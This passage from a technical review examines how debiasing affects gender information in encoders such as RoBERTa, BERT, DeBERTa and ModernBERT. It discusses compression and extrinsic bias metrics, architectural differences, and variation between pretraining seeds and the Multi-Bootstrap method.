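Orgad and colleagues measured the link by fitting straight lines that predict extrinsic bias from compression, with each training run as a data point. The R² of each line is the share of the variation in bias that it accounts for.

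| Extrinsic metric | Occupations, before retraining | Occupations, after | Coreference, before | Coreference, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 difference | – | – | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Sum of TPR gaps | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Correlation of TPR gaps with share of women | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Sum of false-positive gaps | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Sufficiency | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

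Before retraining, six of the ten metrics have an R² above 0.8 on coreference, while the highest R² on occupations is 0.35. The link on occupations gets stronger after retraining, mostly because the subsampled models no longer combine low bias with fairly high compression.

The coreference values are weaker evidence than they seem, because the runs form two clusters. The ordinary and anonymized models are high on both compression and bias, while the two kinds of augmented model are low on both. A straight line fits two such clusters well even if compression and bias are unrelated within each one. If compression and the F1 difference were completely unrelated among runs of the same strategy, the published averages and standard deviations would still give an R² of about 0.8, almost the same as the reported 0.82. So the experiment shows that augmentation lowers both quantities, but it provides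 hardly any evidence that compression predicts which of two similarly trained models is more biased.

The same calculation gives more support to the occupation results. For the sum of TPR gaps after retraining, differences between strategies alone would produce an R² of about 0.27, while the reported value is 0.45, so compression may carry some information about individual runs on that task.

Most of the metrics that don't fit are correlations between gaps and the share of women in each occupation. These shares come from US labour statistics for coreference and from the training data for the occupation task. Orgad and colleagues suspected that this difference mattered. OntoNotes mentions each occupation too rarely to supply shares for coreference, so they recalculated the occupation results with labour statistics, dropping six occupations that had no match.

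The link between compression and the TPR correlation disappeared, and the link for false positives turned negative after retraining. Orgad and colleagues conclude that the correlation metrics are less reliable than the others. This is a problem for their best-known numbers (0.32 rising to 0.70), which come from such a metric. A replication on another encoder has to use the same shares and should also report the sums.

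### Four claims to test on another encoder

A second encoder could confirm some parts of the occupation result and refute others, so it helps to separate them:

- **Ranking:** subsampling lowers extrinsic bias the most, followed by scrubbing and then oversampling.
- **Effect on compression:** scrubbing lowers compression, oversampling raises it, and subsampling leaves it about the same.
- **Prediction:** the lower an encoder's compression, the less biased it is after retraining.
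- **Comparison with CEAT:** compression tracks extrinsic bias better than CEAT does.

Some of these are less secure than others, even on RoBERTa. Subsampling ranks first on all nine metrics, but second place is less certain. Scrubbing takes it on seven metrics and oversampling on two, and oversampling is worse than no debiasing on the sum of false-positive gaps.

The ranking also depends on fine-tuning. When Orgad and colleagues froze the pretrained RoBERTa and trained only the classification layer, with five seeds, oversampling cut the sum of TPR gaps from 3.09 to 1.55, and subsampling cut it to 1.62. Scrubbing didn't reduce it (3.15). This makes sense if balancing reduces the gaps by changing the classification layer and scrubbing does so by changing the encoder. A second encoder could therefore produce a different ranking just because fine-tuning changes it more or less than it changes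 RoBERTa.

Compression after scrubbing or oversampling differs from the ordinary model's by more than five standard errors. After subsampling it differs by less than one, but compression varies so much between runs (the standard deviation is 1.24 for the ordinary model and 1.52 for the subsampled one) that ten seeds could easily miss a real drop of 1. The finding that subsampling has no effect is therefore the weakest part of this claim, and a significant drop on another encoder wouldn't necessarily contradict the RoBERTa result.

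Compression predicts the level of bias after retraining better than it predicts the amount of bias restored. On the sum of TPR gaps and on sufficiency, the four strategies rank in the same order by bias after retraining as by compression. Orgad and colleagues write that compression predicts the amount restored, but taken literally that is wrong. The ordinary and subsampled models have similar compression (4.12 and 3.57), yet retraining raised their TPR correlations by 0.01 and 0.39 respectively. How much bias can return depends on how much the old layer was suppressing.

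False positives are still an exception. The subsampled models had the smallest sum of false-positive gaps before retraining and the largest after it. The oversampled models, which had the highest compression, had the second-smallest sum after retraining. Orgad and colleagues take this as a sign that gender information is only one part of the bias in the vectors. Another part might be the connection between a name and a profession.

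Compression's advantage over CEAT is clear on coreference, where CEAT's R² never exceeds 0.36. CEAT was also lower for the anonymized models, although their predictions were no less biased. On occupations before retraining, compression is clearly ahead on four of the nine metrics, including the sum of false-positive gaps (R² of 0.35 against 0.08). On the other five, which include both TPR metrics, neither measure has an R² above 0.07. After retraining, compression is ahead on all nine, including the TPR correlation (0.30 against 0.05). A replication that covers only TPR gaps and skips the retraining test could therefore find almost no advantage for compression and still agree with the RoBERTa data.

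### The opposite finding on non-social biases

Mendelson and Belinkov's finding that debiasing made word-overlap bias easier to extract is part of a wider pattern. They also studied other shortcuts, such as treating a word like "nobody" as a sign that two sentences contradict each other. Their debiasing methods train a weak model to learn the shortcut, then focus the main model's training on examples that the shortcut doesn't solve.

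For seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, they correlated the models' improvement on misleading examples with the compression of the shortcut information. In six, the correlation was positive, from 0.29 to 0.76. In the seventh it was −0.26, because compression rose even in models that had not become more robust. Each correlation is based on only six to eight models. Compression also rose when they increased the strength of one debiasing method in four steps. On one dataset, however, two debiased models did better on misleading examples than the ordinary model but had lower compression.

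The two studies differ in their debiasing methods and encoders as well as in the type of bias, so their results alone don't show that social biases behave differently from other biases. Mendelson and Belinkov used BERT. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, changed only the debiasing method. They fine-tuned BERT-base on one of the same datasets and measured the compression of word-overlap information, which was 3.29 without debiasing. Three methods of the kind that Mendelson and Belinkov had tested raised it to between 3.68 and 4.34.

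The paper's own method lowered compression to 2.79 and still made the model more robust. It pulls together the vectors of examples that share a label but differ in the shortcut, and pushes apart those that share the shortcut but differ in the label. So even with the same encoder and type of bias, compression can rise or fall depending on the method.

The gender results fit this reading. Oversampling raised compression and scrubbing lowered it on the same encoder and task. A network may need to detect a shortcut before it can discount it, whereas scrubbing removes most of the cues before training. Nobody has tested that explanation on both kinds of bias with one encoder.

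### Tests of the link since 2025

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on Bias in Bios. Because compression fell during fine-tuning, they suggest that much of the bias in fine-tuned models may originate in the classification layer. The retraining test supports this only in part. The new classification layers were all trained on the same biased biographies, yet the sum of TPR gaps ranged from 1.99 for encoders fine-tuned on scrubbed data to 2.59 for those fine-tuned on oversampled data, so the encoder also contributes.

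Other recent tests use generative models. *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias* (Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on neutral openings like "My friend is a nurse". It compared how often the continuation treated the person as a woman or a man with how far the model's internal vector for the same opening pointed along a gender direction. The two measures ranked 14 professions similarly.

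Fine-tuning against gender bias then made the text much more neutral. For electricians, Llama's score went from −0.90 to −0.17, where −1 means that every continuation was about a man. The internal associations weakened only a little, and the stereotypes returned when the model was prompted for a description in the style of the 1950s. This resembles superficial debiasing, except that a prompt, rather than a new classification layer, brings the bias back. The test is less convincing, though, because an unbiased model could also describe 1950s gender roles on request.

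Bouchouchi and colleagues provide stronger evidence through an intervention that the RoBERTa study lacks. They removed the gender direction from the original Llama's vectors while it generated text, and polarization by gender dropped from 0.44 to 0.08, on a scale where 0 means that the model treats all professions alike. The model was therefore using gender information, which a probe alone can't establish. Fine-tuning failed to reduce bias in bedtime stories, so even a real improvement on one task may not carry over to another.

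In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) trained three language models to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as who often struggles to repay a loan. In most settings, the models' decisions on tasks like predicting income also became fairer. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) likewise reports that bias carries over from pretrained models to their uses. It attributes some earlier failures to find a link to the use of different metrics for the pretrained models and for their uses.

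These studies mostly compare professions within one model, or one model before and after an intervention. Comparing different models is harder. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (X, 2026) tested whether eight current models associate certain Chilean surnames with high social status and whether they favor those surnames in decisions such as hiring. Models with stronger associations were not reliably more biased in their decisions (r = 0.20, p = 0.63). Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association but treated the surnames practically alike. A sample of eight models is too small to rule out a moderate link, and the study examined class rather than gender, using the models' answers rather than their vectors.

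Orgad and colleagues recommend compression for comparing alternative models, which is the comparison that matters when choosing between encoders. However, all their RoBERTa evidence comes from differently trained versions of one model.

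## How RoBERTa and DeBERTa differ, and what that could do to gender information

Repeating a RoBERTa experiment on another encoder changes several things at once, and those things vary by encoder. The table compares the base versions of six encoders. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the newest, ModernBERT, which was designed to be fast and to handle long texts.

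| | Layers | Width | Parameters | Positions | Tokenizer and vocabulary | Pretraining text | Objective | CLS trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 12 | 768 | 110M | Absolute, added at the input | WordPiece, 30K | 16 GB | Masked tokens, next-sentence prediction | Yes |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 768 | 124M | Absolute, added at the input | Byte-level BPE, 50K | 160 GB | Masked tokens | No |
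| ALBERT | 12, sharing one set of weights | 768 | 12M | Absolute, added at the input | SentencePiece, 30K | 16 GB | Masked tokens, sentence order | Yes |
| DeBERTa | 12 | 768 | 134M | Relative in every layer, absolute at the end | Same as RoBERTa | 78 GB | Masked tokens | No |
| DeBERTaV3 | 12 | 768 | 184M | Relative in every layer | SentencePiece, 128K | 160 GB | Replaced-token detection | Unclear |
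| ModernBERT | 22 | 768 | 149M | Rotary (a form of relative position) | BPE, 50K | 2 trillion tokens | Masked tokens | No |

WordPiece, SentencePiece and BPE (byte-pair encoding) all keep common words whole and split rare ones into pieces. The last column shows whether pretraining trains the final CLS vector directly, by making a prediction from it.

The papers that introduced these models report measurements of accuracy, speed and size but not of gender information, so the links to gender proposed below are hypotheses, except where a study has tested them.

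### BERT and RoBERTa: the same architecture, trained differently

The parameter counts confirm how little Liu and colleagues changed in BERT's architecture. *A Comparative Evaluation Of Transformer Models For De-Identification Of Clinical Text Data* (2022) lists 108,923,177 weights for BERT-base and 124,086,569 for RoBERTa-base. RoBERTa's vocabulary has 19,743 more entries, each with a vector of 768 numbers, which accounts for all but 768 of the extra weights.

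RoBERTa trains on more text than BERT, uses batches of about 8,000 sequences instead of 256, and hides different words each time a passage is repeated. It also drops next-sentence prediction, a task in which BERT uses the CLS vector to predict whether the second of two text segments followed the first or came from another document.

Next-sentence prediction may have trained BERT to encode gender in the CLS vector. Lan and colleagues found that the task mainly trains a model to recognize topics. A model trained on it scored only 52.0%, about chance, at detecting whether two consecutive segments were in the right order. Gender is a useful clue to the topic, because a segment about "she" and a segment about "he" are more likely to come from different documents. ALBERT's replacement task is to predict the order of two segments from the same document. Gender doesn't help there, because swapping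 the segments doesn't change the gender of the people in them.

If this is right, gender should be easier to extract from pretrained BERT's CLS vector than from RoBERTa's, but equally easy to extract from the average of the other tokens' vectors in both models. If the averages differ just as much as the CLS vectors, the CLS objective doesn't explain the difference.

The RoBERTa results limit how important the pretraining objective can be. No pretraining task uses RoBERTa's CLS vector, yet Orgad and colleagues found that its compression was nearly twice as high after pretraining as in an untrained copy. Fine-tuning also trains the CLS vector in every encoder, which should shrink any difference the pretraining objective caused.

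The training data could matter too. News articles make up 76 of RoBERTa's 160 GB, while BERT's training text includes no news collection. News reports often introduce people by their jobs and then refer to them with a pronoun, which might strengthen the model's association between occupations and gender. If BERT's associations stayed the same after further pretraining on news, that would be evidence against this idea.

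### Disentangled attention

DeBERTa changes the architecture itself, starting with attention, the step in which each token's vector takes in information from the others. In ordinary attention, the network computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. The product of token *i*'s query and token *j*'s key scores how much information *i* should take from *j*. Softmax turns the scores for *i* into weights that add up to one, and the network builds the new vector for *i* from the weighted sum of all the values.

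BERT and RoBERTa add a position vector to each word vector before the first layer, so every query, key and value mixes the word with its place in the text. He and colleagues keep the two apart. In DeBERTa, each token has a content vector, and a separate table has one vector for each relative position, meaning the distance between two tokens. The table covers distances up to about 512 tokens in either direction, and all layers share it. Attention then works as follows:

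1. Compute a query *Q*ᶜ, a key *K*ᶜ and a value *V*ᶜ from each token's content vector.
2. Compute a query *Q*ʳ and a key *K*ʳ from the vector for each relative position.
3. For every pair of tokens, add three products to get the attention score.
4. Divide the scores by √(3*d*), where *d* is the length of the vectors, apply softmax, and take the weighted sum of the content values *V*ᶜ.

The score in step 3 is

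$$\tilde{A}_{i,j} = \underbrace{Q^c_i \cdot K^c_j}_{\text{content-to-content}} + \underbrace{Q^c_i \cdot K^r_{\delta(i,j)}}_{\text{content-to-position}} + \underbrace{K^c_j \cdot Q^r_{\delta(j,i)}}_{\text{position-to-content}}$$

where δ(*i*, *j*) picks the table entry for the distance from *i* to *j*. The first term depends on the two words, wherever they are. The second depends on the reading word and the distance, so a noun can learn to look two tokens ahead whatever stands there. The third depends on the word being read and the distance. A position-to-position term would depend on distance alone, and He and colleagues leave it out because it adds little.

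Take "The nurse said she slept", with invented vectors of length 3, and suppose that the network is updating "nurse". Its content query is (2, 1, 0), and the content key of "she" is (1.5, 1, 2), so the content-to-content term is 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. "She" comes two tokens later. If the position key for that distance is (0.5, 1, −1), the content-to-position term is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. If the position query for the opposite distance is (0, 1, 1), its product with the key of "she" is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. The total is 9, and dividing by √9 gives 3. The other rows of the table work in the same way:

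| "Nurse" reads from | Content-to-content | Content-to-position | Position-to-content | Sum | Sum ÷ 3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| nurse | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.09 |
| said | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.09 |
| she | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 0.69 |
| slept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.09 |

Most of the information "nurse" receives therefore comes from "she", including the pronoun's gender. In the first layer, moving "she" further away would leave the content-to-content term at 4 but change the other two terms. If they were −1 and 0, the sum would be 3, and the weight of "she" would fall to 0.23 (ignoring any words in between).

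RoBERTa can also learn to use distance, but it has to derive it from absolute positions. It needs to learn that tokens 12 and 14 are as far apart as tokens 57 and 59, whereas DeBERTa uses the same position vectors for both pairs. This suggests the hypothesis that the amount of gender information reaching an occupation word in DeBERTa depends mainly on its distance from the pronoun, while in RoBERTa it also depends on where the two words are in the text.

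One could test this hypothesis by placing the same sentence at different points in a longer text and probing the occupation word each time. If RoBERTa's results vary no more than DeBERTa's, the hypothesis is wrong. Orgad and colleagues' WinoBias probe can't settle the question because it hides the pronouns.

Even if the hypothesis is right, either encoder could be the more biased one. An encoder that connects pronouns to the right nouns more reliably would have more gender information in its occupation vectors, but it might also rely less on stereotypes when a sentence's grammar identifies the right answer.

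He and colleagues measured how much the new position terms contribute to accuracy. They trained RoBERTa and DeBERTa from scratch on the same books and Wikipedia text. On the reading comprehension test RACE, RoBERTa scored 66.8% and DeBERTa scored 71.7%. Removing either of DeBERTa's position terms lowered its score by 2.1 to 2.4 points. Probing models trained this way for gender would isolate the effect of architecture much better than comparing the released checkpoints, which also differ in their training data.

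### The enhanced mask decoder

Relative positions are sometimes not enough to predict a hidden word. He et al. give the example "a new store opened beside the new mall", with "store" and "mall" hidden. Both words directly follow "new", but only "store" is the subject, and absolute positions help to distinguish them.

DeBERTa adds absolute position information after the ordinary layers. A component called the enhanced mask decoder combines the encoder's vectors with absolute position vectors and predicts the hidden words. The decoder applies one layer's weights twice. Removing the decoder lowered the score by 1.4 points on RACE but only 0.2 on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

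DeBERTa adds absolute positions late, so its ordinary layers don't receive them directly. Those layers can probably still compute a token's position from its distance to CLS, which always comes first. Missing absolute positions alone are therefore unlikely to cause a difference in gender information.

In a few example sentences, He and colleagues found that DeBERTa's tokens attended most to CLS in the last layer, while RoBERTa's attended heavily to frequent tokens such as "a", "the" and punctuation. They suspect that DeBERTa's pattern is useful because classifiers treat the CLS vector as a summary of the text. If the CLS vector does summarize the text during pretraining, it should contain the gender of the person a biography describes, since this helps to predict hidden pronouns anywhere in the text.

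Heavy attention to CLS is weak evidence for that, however, because a token may attend to CLS just because no other token is relevant. The CLS vector could then be nearly empty. One way to check is to probe for gender in the CLS vectors of both models and of an untrained copy of each. If pretraining improves gender extraction no more in DeBERTa than in RoBERTa, then DeBERTa's attention pattern doesn't matter for gender.

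### DeBERTaV3 and the other recipes called DeBERTa

The name DeBERTa covers models that were built and trained differently. The largest model in the original paper, with 1.5 billion parameters, already had a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about 160 GB of training text and an extra layer that combines neighbouring tokens. He, Gao and Chen (2021) then replaced the training objective in *DeBERTaV3*. They describe the base network as unchanged, but excluding the vocabulary, it has 86 million parameters, compared with 100 million for DeBERTa. According to the original paper, using one set of weights to process both content and position saves the same number, 14 million, so DeBERTaV3 probably does this.

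The new objective, replaced-token detection, trains two networks: a generator and the main network, called the discriminator. The generator is half as deep as the discriminator and learns to fill in masked words. The discriminator receives the text with the generator's guesses in place and predicts whether each token is original or replaced. Only the discriminator is then fine-tuned.

This objective may reward learning gender stereotypes more often than masking does. Suppose that in sentences like "The nurse said she was tired", the pronoun is "she" 90% of the time and "he" 10%, and that the generator has learned these proportions. The generator fills in 15% of the tokens. When it inserts "he", the original was "she" nine times out of ten, so a "he" in the discriminator's input is a replacement with probability 0.15 × 0.9, or 13.5%. For a "she", the probability is 1.5%. The stereotype therefore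 helps the discriminator classify every pronoun, whereas with masking it helps mainly on the 15% of pronouns selected for prediction.

If the hypothesis is right, gender and its association with occupations should be easier to extract from DeBERTaV3 than from a DeBERTa trained on the same text to predict masked tokens. Finding no difference would count against it. Pengcheng He and colleagues trained such a pair and found that the new objective raised accuracy on MNLI from 86.3% to 88.8%, but they didn't examine gender.

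The two networks also share word vectors, and their objectives conflict. Masking pulls the vectors of similar words together, because similar words fit the same gaps, while replaced-token detection pushes them apart so that the discriminator can tell them from each other. DeBERTaV3's solution is gradient-disentangled embedding sharing:

$$E_D = \text{sg}(E_G) + E_\Delta$$

The discriminator's word vectors *E*<sub>D</sub> are the generator's vectors *E*<sub>G</sub> plus a correction *E*<sub>Δ</sub>, which starts at zero. The operator sg ("stop gradient") lets the discriminator's errors change only the correction.

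With fully separate embedding tables, randomly chosen pairs of tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.45 in the generator and 0.02 in the discriminator. With the new method, the discriminator's average was 0.29. "He" and "she" occur in very similar contexts, so replaced-token detection might separate them more than masking does, which would make gender easier for a linear probe to find. These averages don't test that idea because they cover random pairs of tokens. The idea would be wrong if "he" and "she" are as close together in DeBERTaV3 as in the original DeBERTa, relative to other pairs of words.

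It is unclear whether replaced-token detection also trains the CLS vector. The loss formula covers every position, which would include CLS, but the paper doesn't discuss this. The generator presumably never replaces CLS, so the correct label would always be "original" and the network would learn very little from it.

A replication on DeBERTa should therefore give the checkpoint's full name. Orgad and colleagues cite the 2020 paper, which suggests they used the original version, and their findings may not hold for DeBERTaV3.

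### Vocabulary and names

*The Birth of Bias* (2022) studied an LSTM language model, an older type of network that reads text word by word. Gender information occupied a very small part of the model's input word vectors, and changing the bias in those vectors changed the model's downstream bias. If transformers work similarly, the tokenizer matters because it determines which words have their own vectors.

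DeBERTaV3's tokenizer, with 128,000 entries, can keep more first names whole than RoBERTa's, with 50,000. A whole name can have its gender stored directly in its vector, but when a name is split, the network has to combine the pieces before it can represent the name's gender. Gender might therefore be easier to extract from uncommon names in DeBERTaV3 than in RoBERTa.

One could test this by hiding the pronouns and comparing names that RoBERTa splits but DeBERTaV3 keeps whole with names that both keep whole. If the gap between the encoders is the same for both groups, vocabulary isn't the cause. If vocabulary is the cause, the encoders should also differ less on scrubbed biographies, which contain no first names.

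This could contribute to a difference between RoBERTa and BERT, but it cannot explain one between RoBERTa and the original DeBERTa, because those two use the same vocabulary. Some BERT checkpoints also convert all text to lower case, which makes the name "Grace" indistinguishable in spelling from the noun.

### ALBERT and ModernBERT

ALBERT's layers share their weights, so a debiasing method can't alter the upper layers and leave the lower ones mostly intact, as it can in BERT. Debiasing could therefore damage ALBERT's general abilities more than BERT's, for instance when the method is further pretraining on gender-swapped text.

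Lan and colleagues provide some evidence against this. They say that sharing stabilizes training, and they found that vectors change more smoothly from layer to layer in ALBERT than in BERT. But they studied ordinary pretraining, not removing something a model has already learned. The direct test is to debias both encoders until bias has dropped by the same amount, then compare how much accuracy each loses. The hypothesis is wrong if ALBERT loses no more than BERT.

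BERT is pretrained with 10% dropout, but Lan and colleagues removed dropout from their largest ALBERT because the model did better without it. A debiasing method that raises dropout therefore makes a larger change to that model than to BERT, even if both end up at the same rate.

In ModernBERT, tokens attend to the whole text only in every third layer. In the other layers, each token attends to a 128-token window, about 64 tokens on each side. CLS is the first token, so in those layers it attends only to roughly the first 64 tokens, about half of a biography cut at 128. Information from later pronouns can reach CLS only in the global layers or indirectly through the tokens in between.

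ModernBERT's CLS vector might thus contain less gender information when the first pronoun comes late. This should be easy to check by grouping biographies by the position of their first pronoun. If compression falls no faster in ModernBERT than in RoBERTa as the first pronoun comes later, the window makes no difference. The effect may well be small, because biographies tend to use a pronoun early.

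### Choosing a second encoder

What a successful replication shows depends on what the two encoders have in common. This table takes RoBERTa as the starting point:

| Second encoder | Roughly the same as RoBERTa | Different from RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Architecture | Amount and kind of text, tokenizer, next-sentence prediction, length of training |
| DeBERTa | Tokenizer, kind of text, masked-token objective | Attention, handling of positions, amount of text, length of training |
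| DeBERTaV3 | Amount of text | Attention, handling of positions, tokenizer, objective |
| ALBERT | Depth and width | Shared weights, amount and kind of text, tokenizer, sentence-order task |
| ModernBERT | Width, masked-token objective | Almost everything else |

BERT is the best choice for testing whether a result depends on how RoBERTa was trained. If the result holds for both models, it probably doesn't depend on RoBERTa's data, tokenizer or long training, but it may still depend on the architecture they share.

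DeBERTa differs from RoBERTa in its architecture and in parts of its training. It went through about half as many training examples, and it sometimes masks up to three neighbouring tokens together. But all of its text comes from collections that RoBERTa also used, so a result that holds for both models may still depend on the data.

This matters especially for coreference. One of the shared collections, Stories, consists of web text that its creators selected to resemble Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles that WinoBias is modelled on. BERT was not trained on it. If a debiasing method works on WinoBias with RoBERTa and DeBERTa but not with BERT, their training on Stories is one possible reason.

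Testing a RoBERTa result on both BERT and DeBERTa therefore shows more about how general it is than testing it on DeBERTa alone. DeBERTaV3 and ModernBERT are harder tests and more relevant to people choosing an encoder today, but they differ from RoBERTa in so many ways that a failure on either one would not show which difference caused it.

Fine-tuning settings can also make a model fail for reasons unrelated to gender. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa at a learning rate of 0.00005, while He and colleagues tried rates from 0.000015 to 0.00004 for DeBERTa-base. *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (Antoun, Sagot and Seddah, 2025) compares French models of the RoBERTa, DeBERTaV3 and ModernBERT types trained on the same text, and reports that ModernBERT was particularly sensitive to the learning rate. In several cases, only the ModernBERT models failed to learn a question-answering task. Anyone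 repeating a debiasing experiment should tune the learning rate separately for each encoder and check that the undebiased model has learned the task before comparing bias.

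## How much results vary between copies of the same model

Two copies of RoBERTa pretrained from different random seeds would probably give different results in the same debiasing experiment. If RoBERTa and DeBERTa give different results, their designs may be responsible, but interpreting the difference requires knowing how much results usually vary between copies of the same model.

### Three kinds of seed

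A debiasing experiment depends on chance at three stages, each with its own seed:

| Seed | What it determines | Varied in the RoBERTa study? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The encoder's starting weights and the order of the pretraining text | No |
| Fine-tuning | The classification layer's starting weights and the order of the labelled examples | Yes |
| Probe | The probe's starting weights and the order of its examples | Yes |

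A typical debiasing paper uses ten random seeds to vary fine-tuning and, if there is a probe, probing. Orgad and colleagues vary both, but all their RoBERTa runs start from the same public checkpoint. Their results therefore measure how much repeating the fine-tuning would change the numbers, but don't capture any variation from pretraining RoBERTa again.

### Gender bias in 25 copies of BERT

For *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues pretrained BERT-base 25 times, changing only the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 Google TPU chips. All 25 models are public.

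The study measured gender bias with Winogender, a set of 720 coreference sentences that resembles WinoBias and covers 60 occupations. A small network trained on top of each frozen encoder decided whom a pronoun refers to. This training was done five times per encoder, with different seeds. For each occupation, the study measured how the pronoun's gender affected the system's tendency to link the pronoun to that occupation. The bias score is the correlation between this effect and the share of women in the occupation according to US labour statistics.

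Scores for how closely BERT follows occupational stereotypes ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed, although accuracy hardly varied (62.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points). Someone who tested only one copy could have concluded that BERT follows these stereotypes closely or barely at all, depending on the copy.

Some of this variation comes from the small networks rather than the encoders. To separate the two, Sellam and colleagues averaged the five scores for each encoder and found that these averages had a standard deviation of 0.11. Averages of random groups of five scores, regardless of encoder, had a standard deviation of only 0.05. These figures imply that the pretraining seed contributes a standard deviation of about 0.1 and the small network's seed at most about 0.07.

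Copies of a model seem to differ most on text unlike their training data. Sellam and colleagues also fine-tuned the copies to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test examples, copies with the same pretraining seed agreed 93.6% of the time, and copies with different seeds agreed 90.1% of the time. On examples that mislead models relying on words the two sentences share, those figures fell to 88.3% and 81.9%. WinoBias and Winogender are also deliberately unlike the training data, so copies probably differ more in bias than in ordinary accuracy.

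Researchers can also use the 25 copies to test whether a debiasing result holds for BERT in general. Sellam and colleagues pretrained each copy for another 50,000 steps on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns, a form of counterfactual augmentation. The average bias score fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001), and accuracy did not change significantly.

Bias fell in most copies, but by very different amounts. After the extra training, scores ranged from about 0.0 to 0.4, so a copy that started at 0.7 must have improved by at least 0.3, while one that started at 0.1 can't have improved by much more than 0.1. This is partly because a copy with little bias has little to lose. Still, if debiasing reduced bias three times as much in RoBERTa as in DeBERTa, the gap would be no larger than the one between these copies of BERT.

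### Copies of BERT after full fine-tuning

Most debiasing experiments fine-tune the whole encoder instead of freezing it. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) did this with five copies of BERT-large, fine-tuning each 20 times per task. On pronoun resolution, the correlation between the model's gender associations and the share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. This range was about as wide as the one earlier work had found across different types of coreference system (0.31 to 0.55). On a sentence-similarity task, the correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

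D'Amour and colleagues compared the variation between pretraining seeds with the variation within them and reported F statistics of 7.91 for pronouns and 9.66 for similarity. With 20 runs per copy, these values imply that the pretraining seed accounts for roughly 26% of the variance in a single run's score for pronouns and 30% for similarity, with the fine-tuning seed accounting for the rest.

This may seem to justify varying only the fine-tuning seed, but researchers usually report averages. Averaging ten fine-tuning runs cuts the variance from fine-tuning to a tenth and leaves the variance from pretraining as it was. About 80% of the remaining variance then comes from the pretraining seed, and no number of extra fine-tuning runs would reduce that part. (These percentages are rough, because they rest on only five copies.)

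The five copies already differed before fine-tuning. The StereoSet benchmark compares the probabilities a language model gives to stereotypical, anti-stereotypical and meaningless completions of a text, and the copies' overall scores on it spanned 3.35 points. That is a wider spread than among the top six models on the public leaderboard at the time, which included versions of GPT-2, XLNet and BERT.

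### The Multi-Bootstrap

Sellam and colleagues also provide a method, the Multi-Bootstrap, for calculating how uncertain an average over several copies is. An ordinary bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the test examples and recalculates the result each time. The Multi-Bootstrap draws from the pretraining seeds as well:

1. From the *n*ₛ pretraining seeds, draw *n*ₛ at random with replacement, so that some seeds appear more than once and others not at all.
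2. Draw a new set of test examples in the same way.
3. Calculate the score of each drawn seed on the drawn examples. If a seed has several fine-tuning runs, average over all of them.
4. Average the scores of the drawn seeds.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 many times, for instance 1,000, and take the spread of the averages as the uncertainty.

Each repetition yields

$$\hat{\theta}^{*} = \frac{1}{n_s} \sum_{j=1}^{n_s} \hat{L}^{*}(S_j^{*})$$

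where *S*ⱼ* is the *j*th drawn seed and *L̂** is its score on the drawn examples. To test whether debiasing lowers bias, one calculates the difference between the debiased and ordinary models in each repetition. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference has the wrong sign.

Sellam and colleagues prove that this works for large samples if the metric is an average over examples, such as accuracy. They expect it to work for many other metrics but have no proof. For the bias correlation on Winogender, they resample the 60 occupations instead of the sentences.

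How to draw the seeds depends on what one is comparing:

- In a paired design, both versions of a model come from the same checkpoint, for instance before and after debiasing. Each repetition uses the same seeds and examples for both versions.
- In an unpaired design, the two groups of models share no checkpoints, for instance because their architectures differ. Each repetition draws the seeds separately for each group but uses the same examples for both.
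- In a fixed-baseline design, one side of the comparison has several copies and the other has a single score. One calculates a confidence interval for the side with several copies and reports where the single score falls relative to it.

Pairing each copy's scores before and after debiasing can greatly reduce the uncertainty. Suppose three copies score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 before debiasing and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 after it. With paired draws of the seeds, the difference is −0.1 every time. If the six scores came from six unrelated models, the average difference would still be −0.1, but its standard deviation would be 0.13, so bias would appear to rise in many repetitions.

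Sellam and colleagues used the fixed-baseline method to compare their copies with the original BERT checkpoint. The copies scored higher on SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 2.9 points for the difference. Small differences in training, such as training the copies for twice as many steps, may explain the gap, but the result shows that a famous checkpoint may not be typical of even close reproductions.

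Counting only one source of chance leads to false confidence. Sellam and colleagues trained another 25 models on gender-swapped text from the very beginning, to see whether this works better than adding 50,000 steps at the end. The average bias score was 0.192, compared with 0.256 for the models that got the extra steps. (The small discrepancy with the 0.261 reported earlier presumably comes from the random draws.) Whether this counts as an improvement depends on what one resamples:

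| Resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Seeds and occupations | 0.132 |

The full analysis doesn't support the conclusion that training from scratch is clearly better, although an analysis that considered only the seeds would have. With 25 copies, the choice of 60 occupations added more uncertainty than the choice of seeds. Bias in Bios has only 28 occupations, so a correlation across them could be even less certain when applied to occupations in general.

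### Comparing two encoders with one checkpoint each

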